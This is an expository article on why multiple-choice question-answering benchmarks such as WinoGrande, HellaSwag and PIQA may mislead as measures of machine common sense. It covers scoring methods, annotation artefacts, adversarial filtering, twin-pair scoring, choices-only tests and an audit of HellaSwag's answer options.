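# Why question-answering benchmarks can mislead as measures of common sense, and the case for testing generation and dialogue

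## Commonsense benchmarks and the argument against them

In artificial intelligence, "common sense" means the everyday knowledge of objects, events and people that nearly everyone relies on and hardly anyone states, along with the inferences people draw from it. For example, a dropped glass may break, a shop has to be open before anyone can buy something in it, and an insult rarely pleases the person who receives it. Researchers mostly measure common sense in language models, which are programs trained to predict text, with question-answering (QA) benchmarks. These are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the key. Most commonsense benchmarks are multiple-choice. Some researchers doubt that a high score on them shows common sense, and some would rather judge what a model writes or how it behaves in conversation.

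### What counts as common sense

Commonsense inferences hold by default, but new facts can overturn them. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, quote an example from the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Anyone who sees a six-foot person carrying a two-foot person, and hears that they are father and son, will conclude that the taller one is the father. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, and it would change if the smaller person had a grey beard.

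Researchers have not agreed on a definition of common sense. Richardson and Heck (2023), in *Commonsense Reasoning for Conversational AI*, describe commonsense knowledge as knowledge about the world that we can assume every human has, and they note that there is no generally accepted way to write it down. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, treat it as a broad body of background knowledge, from physical objects to norms and emotions, rather than a single skill with clear limits. Do and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that almost none of the recent dataset papers named any feature that sets common sense apart from other knowledge. Most of those papers rely on a 2004 description of it as the millions of basic facts that most people possess, which also covers much of what people learn from books. Do and colleagues' own proposal gives most weight to whether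 a person could pick the knowledge up from experience and whether it rests only on mutual belief.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) goes further and treats common sense as a contested category that varies with place and cultural history, so a benchmark can encode one population's assumptions as if they were universal. These arguments don't make measurement hopeless, but they do mean that a critic who says a benchmark misses real common sense should give some account of what real common sense is.

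### Six benchmarks

The Winograd schema is the oldest of the disputed tests. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it as an alternative to the Turing test. Each problem is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun and two candidates for what it refers to. A typical problem might be "The sofa would not go through the doorway because it was too wide." The model has to say whether "it" is the sofa or the doorway. Replacing "wide" with "narrow" changes the answer from the sofa to the doorway, which is supposed to stop a program from succeeding on word associations alone. Experts wrote the original 273 problems by hand.

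*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) expanded the idea to about 44,000 problems written by paid online workers, with a blank in place of the pronoun. A problem in this style might read "Priya lent Joan an umbrella because _ had left hers at home", with the options Priya and Joan.

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2019) contains 12,247 short questions with five very short answers each, for example "Where does a commuter usually wait for a train?" with the options platform, tunnel, ticket, cockpit and harbour. Wrong options like the last four are called distractors.

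*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) contains 70,000 problems. In each, the model reads the opening of a video caption or a how-to article and picks what comes next from four endings, one real and three machine-written. After "A man rolls out dough on a floured table", the real ending might be that he cuts it into rounds, and a machine-written one might be that he rolls the tray until it rises.

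*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) contains nearly 38,000 questions about motives, feelings and likely next steps, each with three options. A question in this style might say that Sam has broken Lee's favourite mug and ask what Sam will want to do next, with the options being to apologise, to drink from the mug, or to drop it. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) covers physical know-how. It pairs a goal with two proposed solutions, which differ by only a word or two in roughly 60% of cases. For example, the goal might be to stop a door from slamming, and the solutions to hang either a towel or a thread over the top of it.

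The number of options sets how far blind guessing gets. The model scores in this table are history.

| Test | Options | Chance accuracy | Human accuracy | Best model in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2 | 50% | 92–96% | 90.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 88.9% | 55.9% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33.3% | 84.4% | 64.5% |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 94.9% | 77.1% |
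| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 94.0% | 79.1% |

Some of the human scores probably overstate how well the average person would do. Zellers and colleagues took a majority vote of five workers on each question. Bisk and colleagues also used a majority vote, and only from workers who had reached 90% in a qualifying round.

Raw scores on different tests are also hard to compare. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses at random among m options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/m. A model that scores 80% would then know 60% of the answers on a two-option test and 75% on a five-option test. By the same formula, the 2019 results on PIQA and CommonsenseQA, 21 points apart in the table, correspond to knowing about 54% and 45% of the answers.

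### How a choice becomes a score

In 2019 researchers usually trained a model further on thousands of questions from the benchmark. The model read the question with each option in turn, gave each option a score, and chose the one with the highest score. Evaluators now commonly give language models these tests without that extra training and score the answers in one of two ways.

Log-likelihood scoring uses the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The evaluator gives the model the question followed by one option, and records the probability of each token in that option given everything before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the option's log-likelihood. The evaluator repeats this for every option, usually divides each sum by the option's number of tokens because each extra token lowers the sum, and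 takes the option with the highest result as the model's answer.

An example with invented probabilities shows why the division matters. The question is "To dry wet boots overnight, stuff them with", the options are "crumpled old newspaper" and "ice", and each word counts as one token. Suppose the model gives "crumpled" a probability of 0.2, then "old" 0.5, then "newspaper" 0.4. The natural logarithms are −1.61, −0.69 and −0.92, which add up to −3.22. "Ice" has a probability of 0.05 and a logarithm of −3.00, so the model picks ice if the options are scored by their sums. Dividing by the number of tokens changes newspaper's score to −1.07 and leaves ice at −3.00, so the model picks newspaper instead.

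Words that are probable whatever the question can also distort scores, as length does. Where the same labels recur across many questions, Gevers and Daelemans correct for this by subtracting the label's log-probability after the empty input "N/A". They accept that log-likelihood scoring has known flaws, but they use it because it is deterministic and works the same way across very different tasks, whereas grading free text would introduce the grader's biases.

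The other method gives the model the question with all its options, labelled A, B, C and so on, and asks for a letter. A program then finds the letter in the model's reply and checks it against the key. Because the model sees all the options together, it can rule some out, which it cannot do when it sees each option separately. It also has to follow the format, and may lose the mark if it replies with a correct sentence but no letter. For this reason, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends that benchmark builders also test the answer-extracting program for accuracy and bias.

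So "accuracy on HellaSwag" is not quite one quantity. Two laboratories can report different figures for one model without either having made a mistake.

### Two kinds of validity

The dispute is about construct validity, a concept from psychological testing that refers to how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues define it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score supports claims about that ability. Do and colleagues had annotators sort a sample of questions from CommonsenseQA and estimated that 27% of the benchmark's questions, plus or minus nine points, require encyclopedic or other book knowledge instead of common sense. Across CommonsenseQA and its successor, the models they tested scored 4 to 7 points lower on the questions that did require common sense. If a gap of that size holds for CommonsenseQA, the book-knowledge questions raise a model's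 overall score only one or two points above its score on the commonsense questions, which is too little to support the critics' case by itself.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance on other tasks that need the same ability. It is one of several kinds of evidence about construct validity, but a benchmark can have some criterion validity without testing common sense. For example, a benchmark that measured only general skill with English might still predict success at reading social situations, because better models tend to do better at most tasks. A convincing study of prediction therefore has to account for general ability, as Gevers and Daelemans try to do.

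Other language-model benchmarks often leave such questions open too. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How near the ceiling models stand

WinoGrande gives a fair picture of how scores have risen, though all the figures here are historical. The best model in 2019 scored 79.1%. A system called UNICORN later reached 91.2%, within three points of the human score. *WinoWhat* (2025) collects scores for general-purpose models: 87.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, when given a few worked examples, 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model of the same year, and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B in 2024.

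None of these models dates from 2025 or 2026. In an August 2026 paper, Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 models on four of the six benchmarks, but their newest models are from 2024, and they report correlations and rankings instead of raw accuracies. The earlier trend makes it reasonable to infer, but does not establish, that current frontier models score at or close to human accuracy on the six tests.

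*BrainBench* (March 2026) consists of 100 commonsense brainteasers that people find trivially easy. The best of eight frontier models answered 80.3% of them correctly, though stronger models have appeared since. Each of the 20 question categories targets a particular way in which models fail, so the score is weak evidence of how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use. It does show that, as late as March, frontier models could still get new questions wrong when people find the answers obvious.

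*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports UNICORN's score of 91.2% and says it came "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". Many critics would agree, but that judgement requires some measure of progress other than the benchmark, and the hard part of the dispute is finding one that deserves more trust.

### The complaint and its premises

In *Designing a strong test for measuring true common-sense reasoning*, a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2022) observed that the typical benchmarks consist of question answering. They argued that testing the full complexity of common sense requires more comprehensive methods grounded in theory. They were writing about the models of the time, such as BERT and GPT-3.

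Santos, Shen and colleagues (2022) give fuller reasoning in a longer paper from the same group, *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*. They object that builders put many QA benchmarks together ad hoc, without a theory of what common sense contains, and that models may be fitting statistical quirks of a benchmark's training questions. They also give three reasons why multiple choice became the dominant format, none of which concerns how well it measures anything: early organised efforts used it, a computer can mark it easily, and a large programme of the US defence research agency DARPA relied on it to assess the teams it funded.

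Their remedy, however, is another QA benchmark. Its categories, such as time, space and emotions, come from a formal theory of commonsense concepts. The model answers yes or no to each candidate answer separately, and more than one can be right. The group objected more to how people build the questions than to using questions as a test.

In their survey of conversational AI, Richardson and Heck call QA evaluation of common sense "limited and even misleading", citing the 2022 comment. They report that many in the field now want measures that don't use the QA format, and give as an example Yejin Choi, who co-authored four of the six benchmarks described above. They support their criticism with a few trial conversations with chatbots, but report no experiment on QA benchmarks.

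Neither the comment nor the survey sets the argument out in steps. With the parts that other critics have supplied, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A model can earn accuracy by shortcuts, which are ways of reaching the keyed answer that bypass common sense.
2. Some answer keys are wrong or contestable.
3. Choosing an answer is a different ability from producing one.
4. Scores do not carry over to other tasks that need common sense.
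5. Tests of generation and dialogue avoid these faults.

The conclusion is that researchers should judge common sense by what a model writes or how it converses.

Researchers have worried about shortcuts for as long as the benchmarks have existed. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues asked whether gains on Winograd schemas and on SWAG, the forerunner of HellaSwag, were genuine progress. WinoGrande and HellaSwag were themselves attempts to close off shortcuts in earlier tests. Answer keys can also be unreliable, since Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found HellaSwag questions with misleading prompts or several equally correct options. While models were nearing human scores on the public leaderboards, Kejriwal and Shen (2020) asked in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*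 whether that performance carries over beyond the benchmarks.

Shortcuts and faulty answer keys are defects of particular items, and a careful editor could in principle remove them. If choosing an answer and producing one are different abilities, editing the items won't solve the problem. When good benchmark performance fails to carry over to other tasks, the cause could be any of these problems or faults in the other tasks. The recommendation to switch to free-form and conversational tests depends on the fifth premise, that those tests have less serious faults. If their faults are just as bad, the other four premises show only that common sense is hard to measure.

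One conclusion critics draw is that QA accuracy overstates competence. Correcting for guessing shows how large the effect could be. Suppose patterns in the wording of a two-option test let a model pick the keyed answer 75% of the time when it doesn't know it, instead of the 50% expected from blind guessing. A score of 80% would then mean that the model knows 20% of the answers, not the 60% implied by assuming blind guessing.

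The weaker conclusion is that QA accuracy is uninformative, a poor guide to competence that may err in either direction. Errors in the answer key can support this conclusion without showing that accuracy overstates competence. If a tenth of the keyed answers are wrong, a model with faultless common sense scores around 90%, which understates its competence. A test can also overstate competence and still be informative. A benchmark that added ten points to every model's score would still rank the models correctly, which is enough for someone choosing between two of them. Evidence of shortcuts therefore bears mainly on overstatement, and whether the scores are informative depends more on how well they predict performance elsewhere.

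## How answer options come to give the answer away

The critics' first premise is that a model can score well by using shortcuts, most of which depend on how people or programs wrote the questions. An annotation artefact is a pattern, left by the way a dataset was written, that distinguishes right options from wrong ones without the intended reasoning. For example, if the right answer in a quiz is usually the longest option, length is an artefact, and always picking the longest option is a shortcut because it bypasses the ability being tested.

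An artefact is a property of the data, and a researcher can often find it by counting, without running a model. On a test with four options, length is an artefact if the longest option is right much more than a quarter of the time. A shortcut is something a model does, so a researcher has to test for it by changing the question so that a different answer becomes right while the artefact still points to the old one, and then seeing which answer the model chooses. Either can occur without the other, since a model may ignore an artefact, and a model that has memorised a published answer key takes a shortcut that needs no artefact.

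### The habits of crowd workers

The best-known early evidence comes from a related task, natural language inference (NLI). The task is to determine whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, researchers gave online crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

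Classifiers can often choose the correct label without seeing the premise, which should not be possible. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using little more than counts of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test items correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, the figures were about 53% and 35%. At the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. It reached 69% on SNLI and did better than always giving the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

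A dataset can contain cues that give the answer away even if a hypothesis-only model fails to beat chance on it. One of the other four datasets consists of pronoun problems much like Winograd schemas, and the hypothesis-only model scored 50% on it, which is chance. But the best reported system with access to both sentences also scored about 50%, so the models of 2018 may have been too weak to find any cues in the dataset.

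Gururangan and colleagues traced the cues in SNLI to shortcuts workers took. Adding a negation is a quick way to write a false sentence, so "nobody" and "no" signalled contradiction. "Sleeping" did too, since it contradicts almost any activity, and so did "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. For a true sentence, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted part of the caption. For a neutral one, they often added a reason or a purpose, which made it longer, and half of all hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. Some of this may have come from the instructions, whose worked example changed two dogs in a field to "animals outdoors" and gave running puppies a purpose, "to catch a stick".

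The problem is the distribution of these sentences, not any single item, so an editor who checks the items one at a time is unlikely to notice it.

### A model that mostly ignored the artefact

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether full NLI models, which read both sentences, were using these cues. They split SNLI's test items into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those that it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. That conclusion is stronger than the scores support, because a model that relied entirely on the same cues would have scored close to zero on the second group, where the classifier got every item wrong.

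In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model trained on both sentences ignores the premise. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on SNLI, and it reached 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences. They then picked items likely to contain artefacts, kept each hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became right. For example, one hypothesis had a little girl riding an ox in a desert, which was false when the premise put her in a green field, so they changed the premise to put her in the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and get the new item wrong.

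On the 300 rewritten SNLI items, the model that read both sentences averaged 73%. It scored 42% where a neutral hypothesis had become a true one, and between 76% and 90% on the other five kinds of change. A model could score 70% from SNLI's artefacts alone, but this one mostly did not depend on them. Its drop from 91% to 73% suggests that it relied on them somewhat, although the rewritten premises may also be harder for other reasons.

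Results for other models and datasets are less reassuring. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced one part of the input, such as the premise, with the same part of a random other item, which nearly always makes the old answer wrong. They counted how often models changed their answers on ten datasets, and found that reliance on partial input varied mainly with the dataset. When they gave GPT-3 more worked examples, its accuracy rose but it became less sensitive to the swap. Researchers still train hypothesis-only models, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), but the score of such a model describes the dataset, not the separate model being evaluated.

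### Machine-written distractors and adversarial filtering

One way to escape the habits of crowd workers is to have a program write the wrong answers. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, did this for the forerunner of HellaSwag, which asks what happens next in a video. It creates a new problem, because the right ending comes from a person and the wrong ones from a machine, and anything that distinguishes human from machine prose gives the answer away. Their remedy was adversarial filtering, which works as follows:

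1. Take two consecutive captions of a video. The second supplies the right ending. A language model writes 1,023 other endings for the same opening.
2. Assign nine of the machine's endings to each opening.
3. Train a classifier on a random 80% of the openings to tell the human ending from the machine's.
4. On the remaining 20%, look for machine endings that the classifier rates below the human one. For each opening, swap two of these for endings from the pool that the classifier finds more convincing.
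5. Draw a new random split and repeat until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.
6. Show a crowd worker the human ending among five of the surviving machine endings, and keep the item if the worker ranks the human ending first or second. Drop any machine ending that the worker ranks first or calls gibberish.

The classifier combined four models of style, which used features such as length, word choice, short runs of words, and the pattern of common words and parts of speech. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Zellers and colleagues deliberately did not filter by meaning, though they noted that some events, such as riding a horse using a hose, are unlikely whatever came before.

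BERT, a language model that Google released later the same year, soon scored 86.7% on SWAG. Zellers and colleagues investigated why when they built HellaSwag. BERT's score fell by less than ten points when they shuffled the words within every ending, so it relied largely on vocabulary. It also did well without the opening.

A filter can remove only the differences that its classifier can detect. Suppose the classifier just counts words, and people tend to write "then picks up the ball" where the machine tends to write "picks up the ball then". The word counts are identical, so the filter leaves both endings in place, and any model that is sensitive to word order can tell them apart.

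The filtering also depends on the pool of endings. When Zellers and colleagues repeated it on the old machine endings with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because too few of the endings could fool it. With endings from GPT, which generates better text, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and the large version of BERT to filter them. This made the test hard for the models of 2019, but the protection depends on which model does the filtering. When the smaller version of BERT filtered the how-to items, the larger version, with three times as many parameters, still got 63% right. When the larger version did the filtering, it got about 41%. Every frontier model of 2026 is far stronger than either, so filtering done in 2019 does not guarantee that the endings are free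 of cues these models can detect.

Filtering can also damage a test, because it favours any machine-written ending that looks human to the classifier, including endings that make sense. On the video items, people chose the human ending only 60% of the time after the automatic filtering. Crowd workers then picked out realistic machine endings for replacement over several further rounds, which raised the figure to 94%.

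### AFLite, the filter behind WinoGrande

WinoGrande has no pool of spare distractors to draw on, because crowd workers wrote each sentence with its two candidate answers already in it. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore designed a filter, AFLite, that deletes whole items:

1. Train RoBERTa further on 6,000 of the 53,000 collected items, then discard those 6,000.
2. Use it to turn each of the other 47,000 items into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. This happens only once, which makes AFLite much cheaper than SWAG's filter.
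3. Train 64 linear classifiers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 embeddings. A linear classifier does no more than weight the numbers and add them up.
4. Let each classifier predict the answers to the items outside its own sample. In the first round, an item receives about 50 predictions.
5. Delete the 500 items with the highest share of correct predictions, or fewer if not that many have a share above 75%.
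6. Repeat until a round deletes fewer than 500 items or fewer than 10,000 remain.

This left 12,282 items. The reasoning is that a classifier this crude can succeed only through some pattern that recurs across the dataset. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on WinoGrande, gives the example of a deleted pair that linked advanced rock climbing with being strong. Both are impressive, and the pattern of matching one impressive thing with another can recur in sentences that share no words, where word counts would miss it. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite also removes examples with biases nobody had identified beforehand, whereas earlier methods dealt only with known ones.

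AFLite can't distinguish artefacts from facts, though. An item may be easy to predict because RoBERTa's embedding already holds the relevant knowledge, such as that people who do advanced rock climbing are usually strong. AFLite also misses any cue that the embedding doesn't capture or that a linear classifier can't extract. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* points to a surviving item in which one man has been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and another with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves.

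### Twin sentences

Winograd schemas rely on careful writing rather than a filter like WinoGrande's. Each schema has two versions, called twins, such as the "wide" and "narrow" sentences about the sofa. The designers planned to ask only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any cue that doesn't involve the changed word points to the same noun in both twins, so it is right exactly half the time. This makes word order, grammar and a general preference for one noun over the other useless as cues.

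Changing one word in a schema does not prevent that word from being associated with one of the nouns. The designers therefore added a rule that readers must not be able to find the answer just from which words tend to appear together. A schema in which a race car zooms past a school bus "because it was going so fast" breaks the rule, since "race car" and "fast" often appear together. If every schema followed the rule, looking up word combinations on the web would be little help. The rule was hard to apply, partly because it never specified which body of text to use for counting word combinations.

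Trichelair and colleagues had annotators check the 273 original problems and found that 37 were associative, meaning that word association favours the right answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired in one version and removed in the other. People associate repairs with roofs and removal with fallen trees, so word association solves both versions.

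The largest GPT-2 model tested scored 91.9% on the associative problems and 65.7% on the rest. There were so few associative problems that its overall score, 69.2%, was only 3.5 points higher than its score without them. A later RoBERTa model scored 89.7% on the full set and 89.5% on the non-associative problems, so the associations that annotators could spot explain very little of the rise to 90%.

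In another, more damaging check, they swapped the two candidates in the 131 problems where this was possible, for example by writing Emma for Janie and Janie for Emma. This also swaps the right answer, but the same GPT-2 model changed its choice in only 63% of cases. In the rest, it chose the same name or noun both times, even though that word's role in the sentence had changed.

It also became possible again to look up answers, in a way the design did not cover. The claim that a large body of text would not help much depended on nobody having posted the answers online. The schemas have been on the web for years, and GPT-3's training text included some of them.

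### When both twins have to be right

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed giving credit only when a model answers both twins correctly. This lowers a guesser's expected score from 50% to 25%.

Suppose a model can solve 60 out of 100 pairs and guesses at random on each sentence in the other 40. It gets 120 sentences right by solving them and about 40 by luck, which is 80% of the 200 sentences. Scored by pairs, it gets the 60 it can solve and about 10 by luck, or 70%. If it instead always picks the first noun in the other 40 pairs, it still scores 80% on single sentences but only 60% on pairs. Pair scoring halves the credit for guessing and removes all credit for any cue that doesn't depend on the changed word. It doesn't help with the tree and roof example, where association gets both twins right.

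Elazar and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and scored it both ways. They also deleted the two answer nouns from each sentence, but still offered them as answers, to see how often the model would choose correctly when the sentence no longer made sense.

| Test | Single sentences | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Winograd schemas, nouns deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
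| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande, nouns deleted | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% |

The scores without nouns suggest that the original schemas contain artefacts and that WinoGrande, which was filtered with AFLite to remove them, contains fewer. The model may have solved some schemas from memory, since it solved the most famous one, about a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase, with both objects missing.

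The drop from single to pair scores is harder to interpret, because some drop is inevitable when a guesser is less likely to get both sentences of a pair right than one. A model that knew some WinoGrande pairs, guessed on the rest and scored 71.5% on single sentences would get about 57% of pairs right. RoBERTa got 58.5%, so pair scoring revealed no weakness there that a correction for guessing would have missed. On the original schemas, the same calculation predicts 85%, but RoBERTa got 79.4%. The percentages imply that it failed 28 of 136 pairs and got exactly one sentence right in each. This means it chose the same noun both times, as if the changed word made no difference.

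The researchers also tested models with no training on such problems, by hiding the changed word and letting the model choose between the two possibilities. The best of them, ALBERT, scored 58.7% on single WinoGrande sentences and 20.8% on pairs. The researchers called this performance random because the pair score was below the 25% expected by chance. Their percentages fit 144 pairs, of which ALBERT got both sentences right in 30, one in 109 and neither in 5. Coin flips would give about 36, 72 and 36. ALBERT evidently had a strong preference for one of the two words regardless of the sentence, but in the 35 pairs where its choice varied, it got both sentences right in 30. That looks like a little genuine knowledge, which the pair score doesn't show. These models date from 2019, so the results are not direct evidence about current ones.

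Pair scoring also needs intact pairs, and AFLite often deleted one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that a third of the items left after filtering had no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* counted 56%. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on all of WinoGrande's development items (those set aside for checking models) but 71.5% on those that still had a twin, which implies about 84% on those without. Breaking up pairs probably let back in some of the cues that the twin design had blocked.

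### Word association as common sense

Much of this research treats word association as the opposite of common sense, which is debatable. Knowing that roofs get repaired and fallen trees get removed is everyday knowledge, and a person who reads the sentence about the storm probably uses it. Poliak and colleagues accept that world knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, even when a model uses it to label a hypothesis without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues warn against just deleting the easy items, because a model that has learned to link "dog" with "animal" has learned something true. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that removing too few correlations leaves spurious ones in the data, while removing too many discards meaningful information. It discusses one definition that counts every simple correlation between a single word and the right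 answer as spurious, which would rule out much of what people know.

One reply is that some associations hold in the world and others only in the dataset. In SNLI, the word "cat" is a sign that a sentence is false because of the photographs its builders happened to use. A model that learned this would have a rule that is useless for any other task.

A true association may not be enough, because common sense includes noticing when the usual expectation fails. In the sentence "The school bus overtook the race car because it was going so slowly," association links slowness with the bus, but anyone who understands overtaking knows that "it" is the race car. If association and understanding lead to the same answer on every item in a test, a high score is evidence of everyday knowledge but not of the ability to reason with it. To show that a score overstates common sense, a critic needs to find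 either cues that hold only in the dataset or items like this one on which the model chooses the associated answer and is wrong.

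## Answering without seeing the question

Researchers who look for artefacts by counting words find only the ones they thought to count. The choices-only test avoids this limit. Researchers give a model the answer options without the question and measure how often it still picks the answer marked correct, much as others gave classifiers an NLI hypothesis without its premise.

The earlier HellaSwag-style item about a man rolling out dough shows why a model might choose the right ending without seeing the question. An ending in which he rolls the tray until it rises is odd in any context, so a model can reject it without having read about the dough.

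### How the test works

1. Remove the question and keep the options.
2. Have the model answer as usual. The evaluator either requests a letter or uses log-likelihood scoring.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of a guesser. If the right answer is at A more often than anywhere else, the fair comparison is with always answering A, known as the majority baseline.
4. Run the same model on the complete questions, to see how much the question adds.

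Step 3 needs care because many models favour one position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models only the options from a Ukrainian examination for judges. On about 7,900 four-option questions, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 29.2%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Most of that difference came from its preference for A, which it chose 92% of the time and which was right in 29% of the questions. The score expected from such a preference alone is found by multiplying the share of answers the model gives to each letter by the share of questions for which that letter is right, then adding the four products. For this model the sum is 28.7%, so it got almost nothing from the options' content.

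A second control puts the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores the content of the options picks each position at a fixed rate, and that rate is its accuracy when the right answer is there. The four rates add up to 100%, so its average accuracy is exactly 25%, even if it strongly favors one position. On 400 of the examination questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 averaged about 50%, which a preference for certain positions can't explain.

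A score above chance after these controls shows that the model can detect something in the options that points to the keyed answer, but not what that something is. The model may have picked up an artefact, remembered the test item, noticed that only one option is a true statement, or worked out what the question must have been.

A chance score on a choices-only test is also weak evidence that a benchmark has no shortcuts. In WinoGrande, the options are two names or nouns, which give no information about the situation by themselves. A model could still use a link between an option and a word in the sentence, such as "race car" and "fast". The choices-only test can't detect that link because it leaves out the sentence.

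### Early results

Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Learn Commonsense Knowledge?*, ran the test on four commonsense benchmarks, using a 7-billion-parameter language model that had not been trained on them. They scored each answer option by its average log-likelihood per token, with and without the question. Without the question, the model beat random guessing by more than 26 points on HellaSwag and more than 21 on PIQA, but did about as well as random guessing on WinoGrande and SocialIQA. It did better with the question, but on all four benchmarks its score was still closer to its answer-only score than to the score of UNICORN, the best system at the time.

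They also found that scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and the scoring formula. The same model scored 50.8% on HellaSwag with the worst combination and 70.5% with the best. Choices-only scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers used the same method.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four models of the time on HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (academic and professional questions). They left out the question, showed the model all the options together and asked for the letter of the right one, after 5 to 25 worked examples. The model beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 70B scored 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline. HellaSwag was also the only one of the three benchmarks that paired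 human-written right answers with machine-generated wrong ones.

An option's wording can suggest that it is correct, either on its own or only in comparison with the others. To separate these cases, Balepur and colleagues showed the model each option alone and had it label the option true or false. If the model labeled two options true and one was the keyed answer, it got half a mark, because it would have to guess between them. If it labeled none true, it got a quarter.

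On ARC and MMLU, models did worse when they judged each option separately as true or false than when they saw all the options together, so comparing options helped them. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better judging each ending separately. That would make sense if many of the machine-written endings sound wrong on their own. Falcon did so badly at the true-or-false task that the researchers left it out of the comparison.

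### An audit of HellaSwag

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov and colleagues examined the endings. The first version of their audit used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to label faults in all 10,042 questions of HellaSwag's validation set, which most people use for testing. About a third of the questions come from video captions and the rest from how-to articles.

| Fault | All questions | Video captions | How-to articles |
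|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical question text | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Ungrammatical right option | 6.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| Ungrammatical wrong option | 39.4% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| Nonsensical right option | 1.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Nonsensical wrong option | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Other options equally good | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No sensible option | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Labeller disagreed with the key | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

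Some of these rates are more reliable than others. For a later version of the audit, the researchers used a different labelling model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also had two people label 100 of the questions. The two people agreed reasonably well about grammar, on between 73 and 86 of the 100 questions depending on the part. They agreed on whether any wrong option was implausible in itself for only 40 questions, which is worse than chance. Their lists of equally good alternatives hardly overlapped with each other or with the model's. The two most striking figures in the table, 84.5% and 21.1%, therefore depend on judgements that people don't make consistently.

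The faults are much more common in wrong options than in right ones, so a model could score well by choosing the least faulty ending. Grammatical errors help only a little, since questions with them in a wrong option were 1 to 3 points easier for the models than the benchmark as a whole. Length is a stronger cue. Llama 3.2 1B, scored by log-likelihood, got 72% of questions right when the right ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was.

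Chizhov and colleagues also labelled grammatical errors in PIQA, WinoGrande, and Global PIQA, a later multilingual test in the style of PIQA. In PIQA and Global PIQA, errors in the wrong solution made questions easier for Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized Google model. WinoGrande's options had no such errors, but errors in its sentences made the questions harder, so bad grammar can raise or lower a score depending on where it appears.

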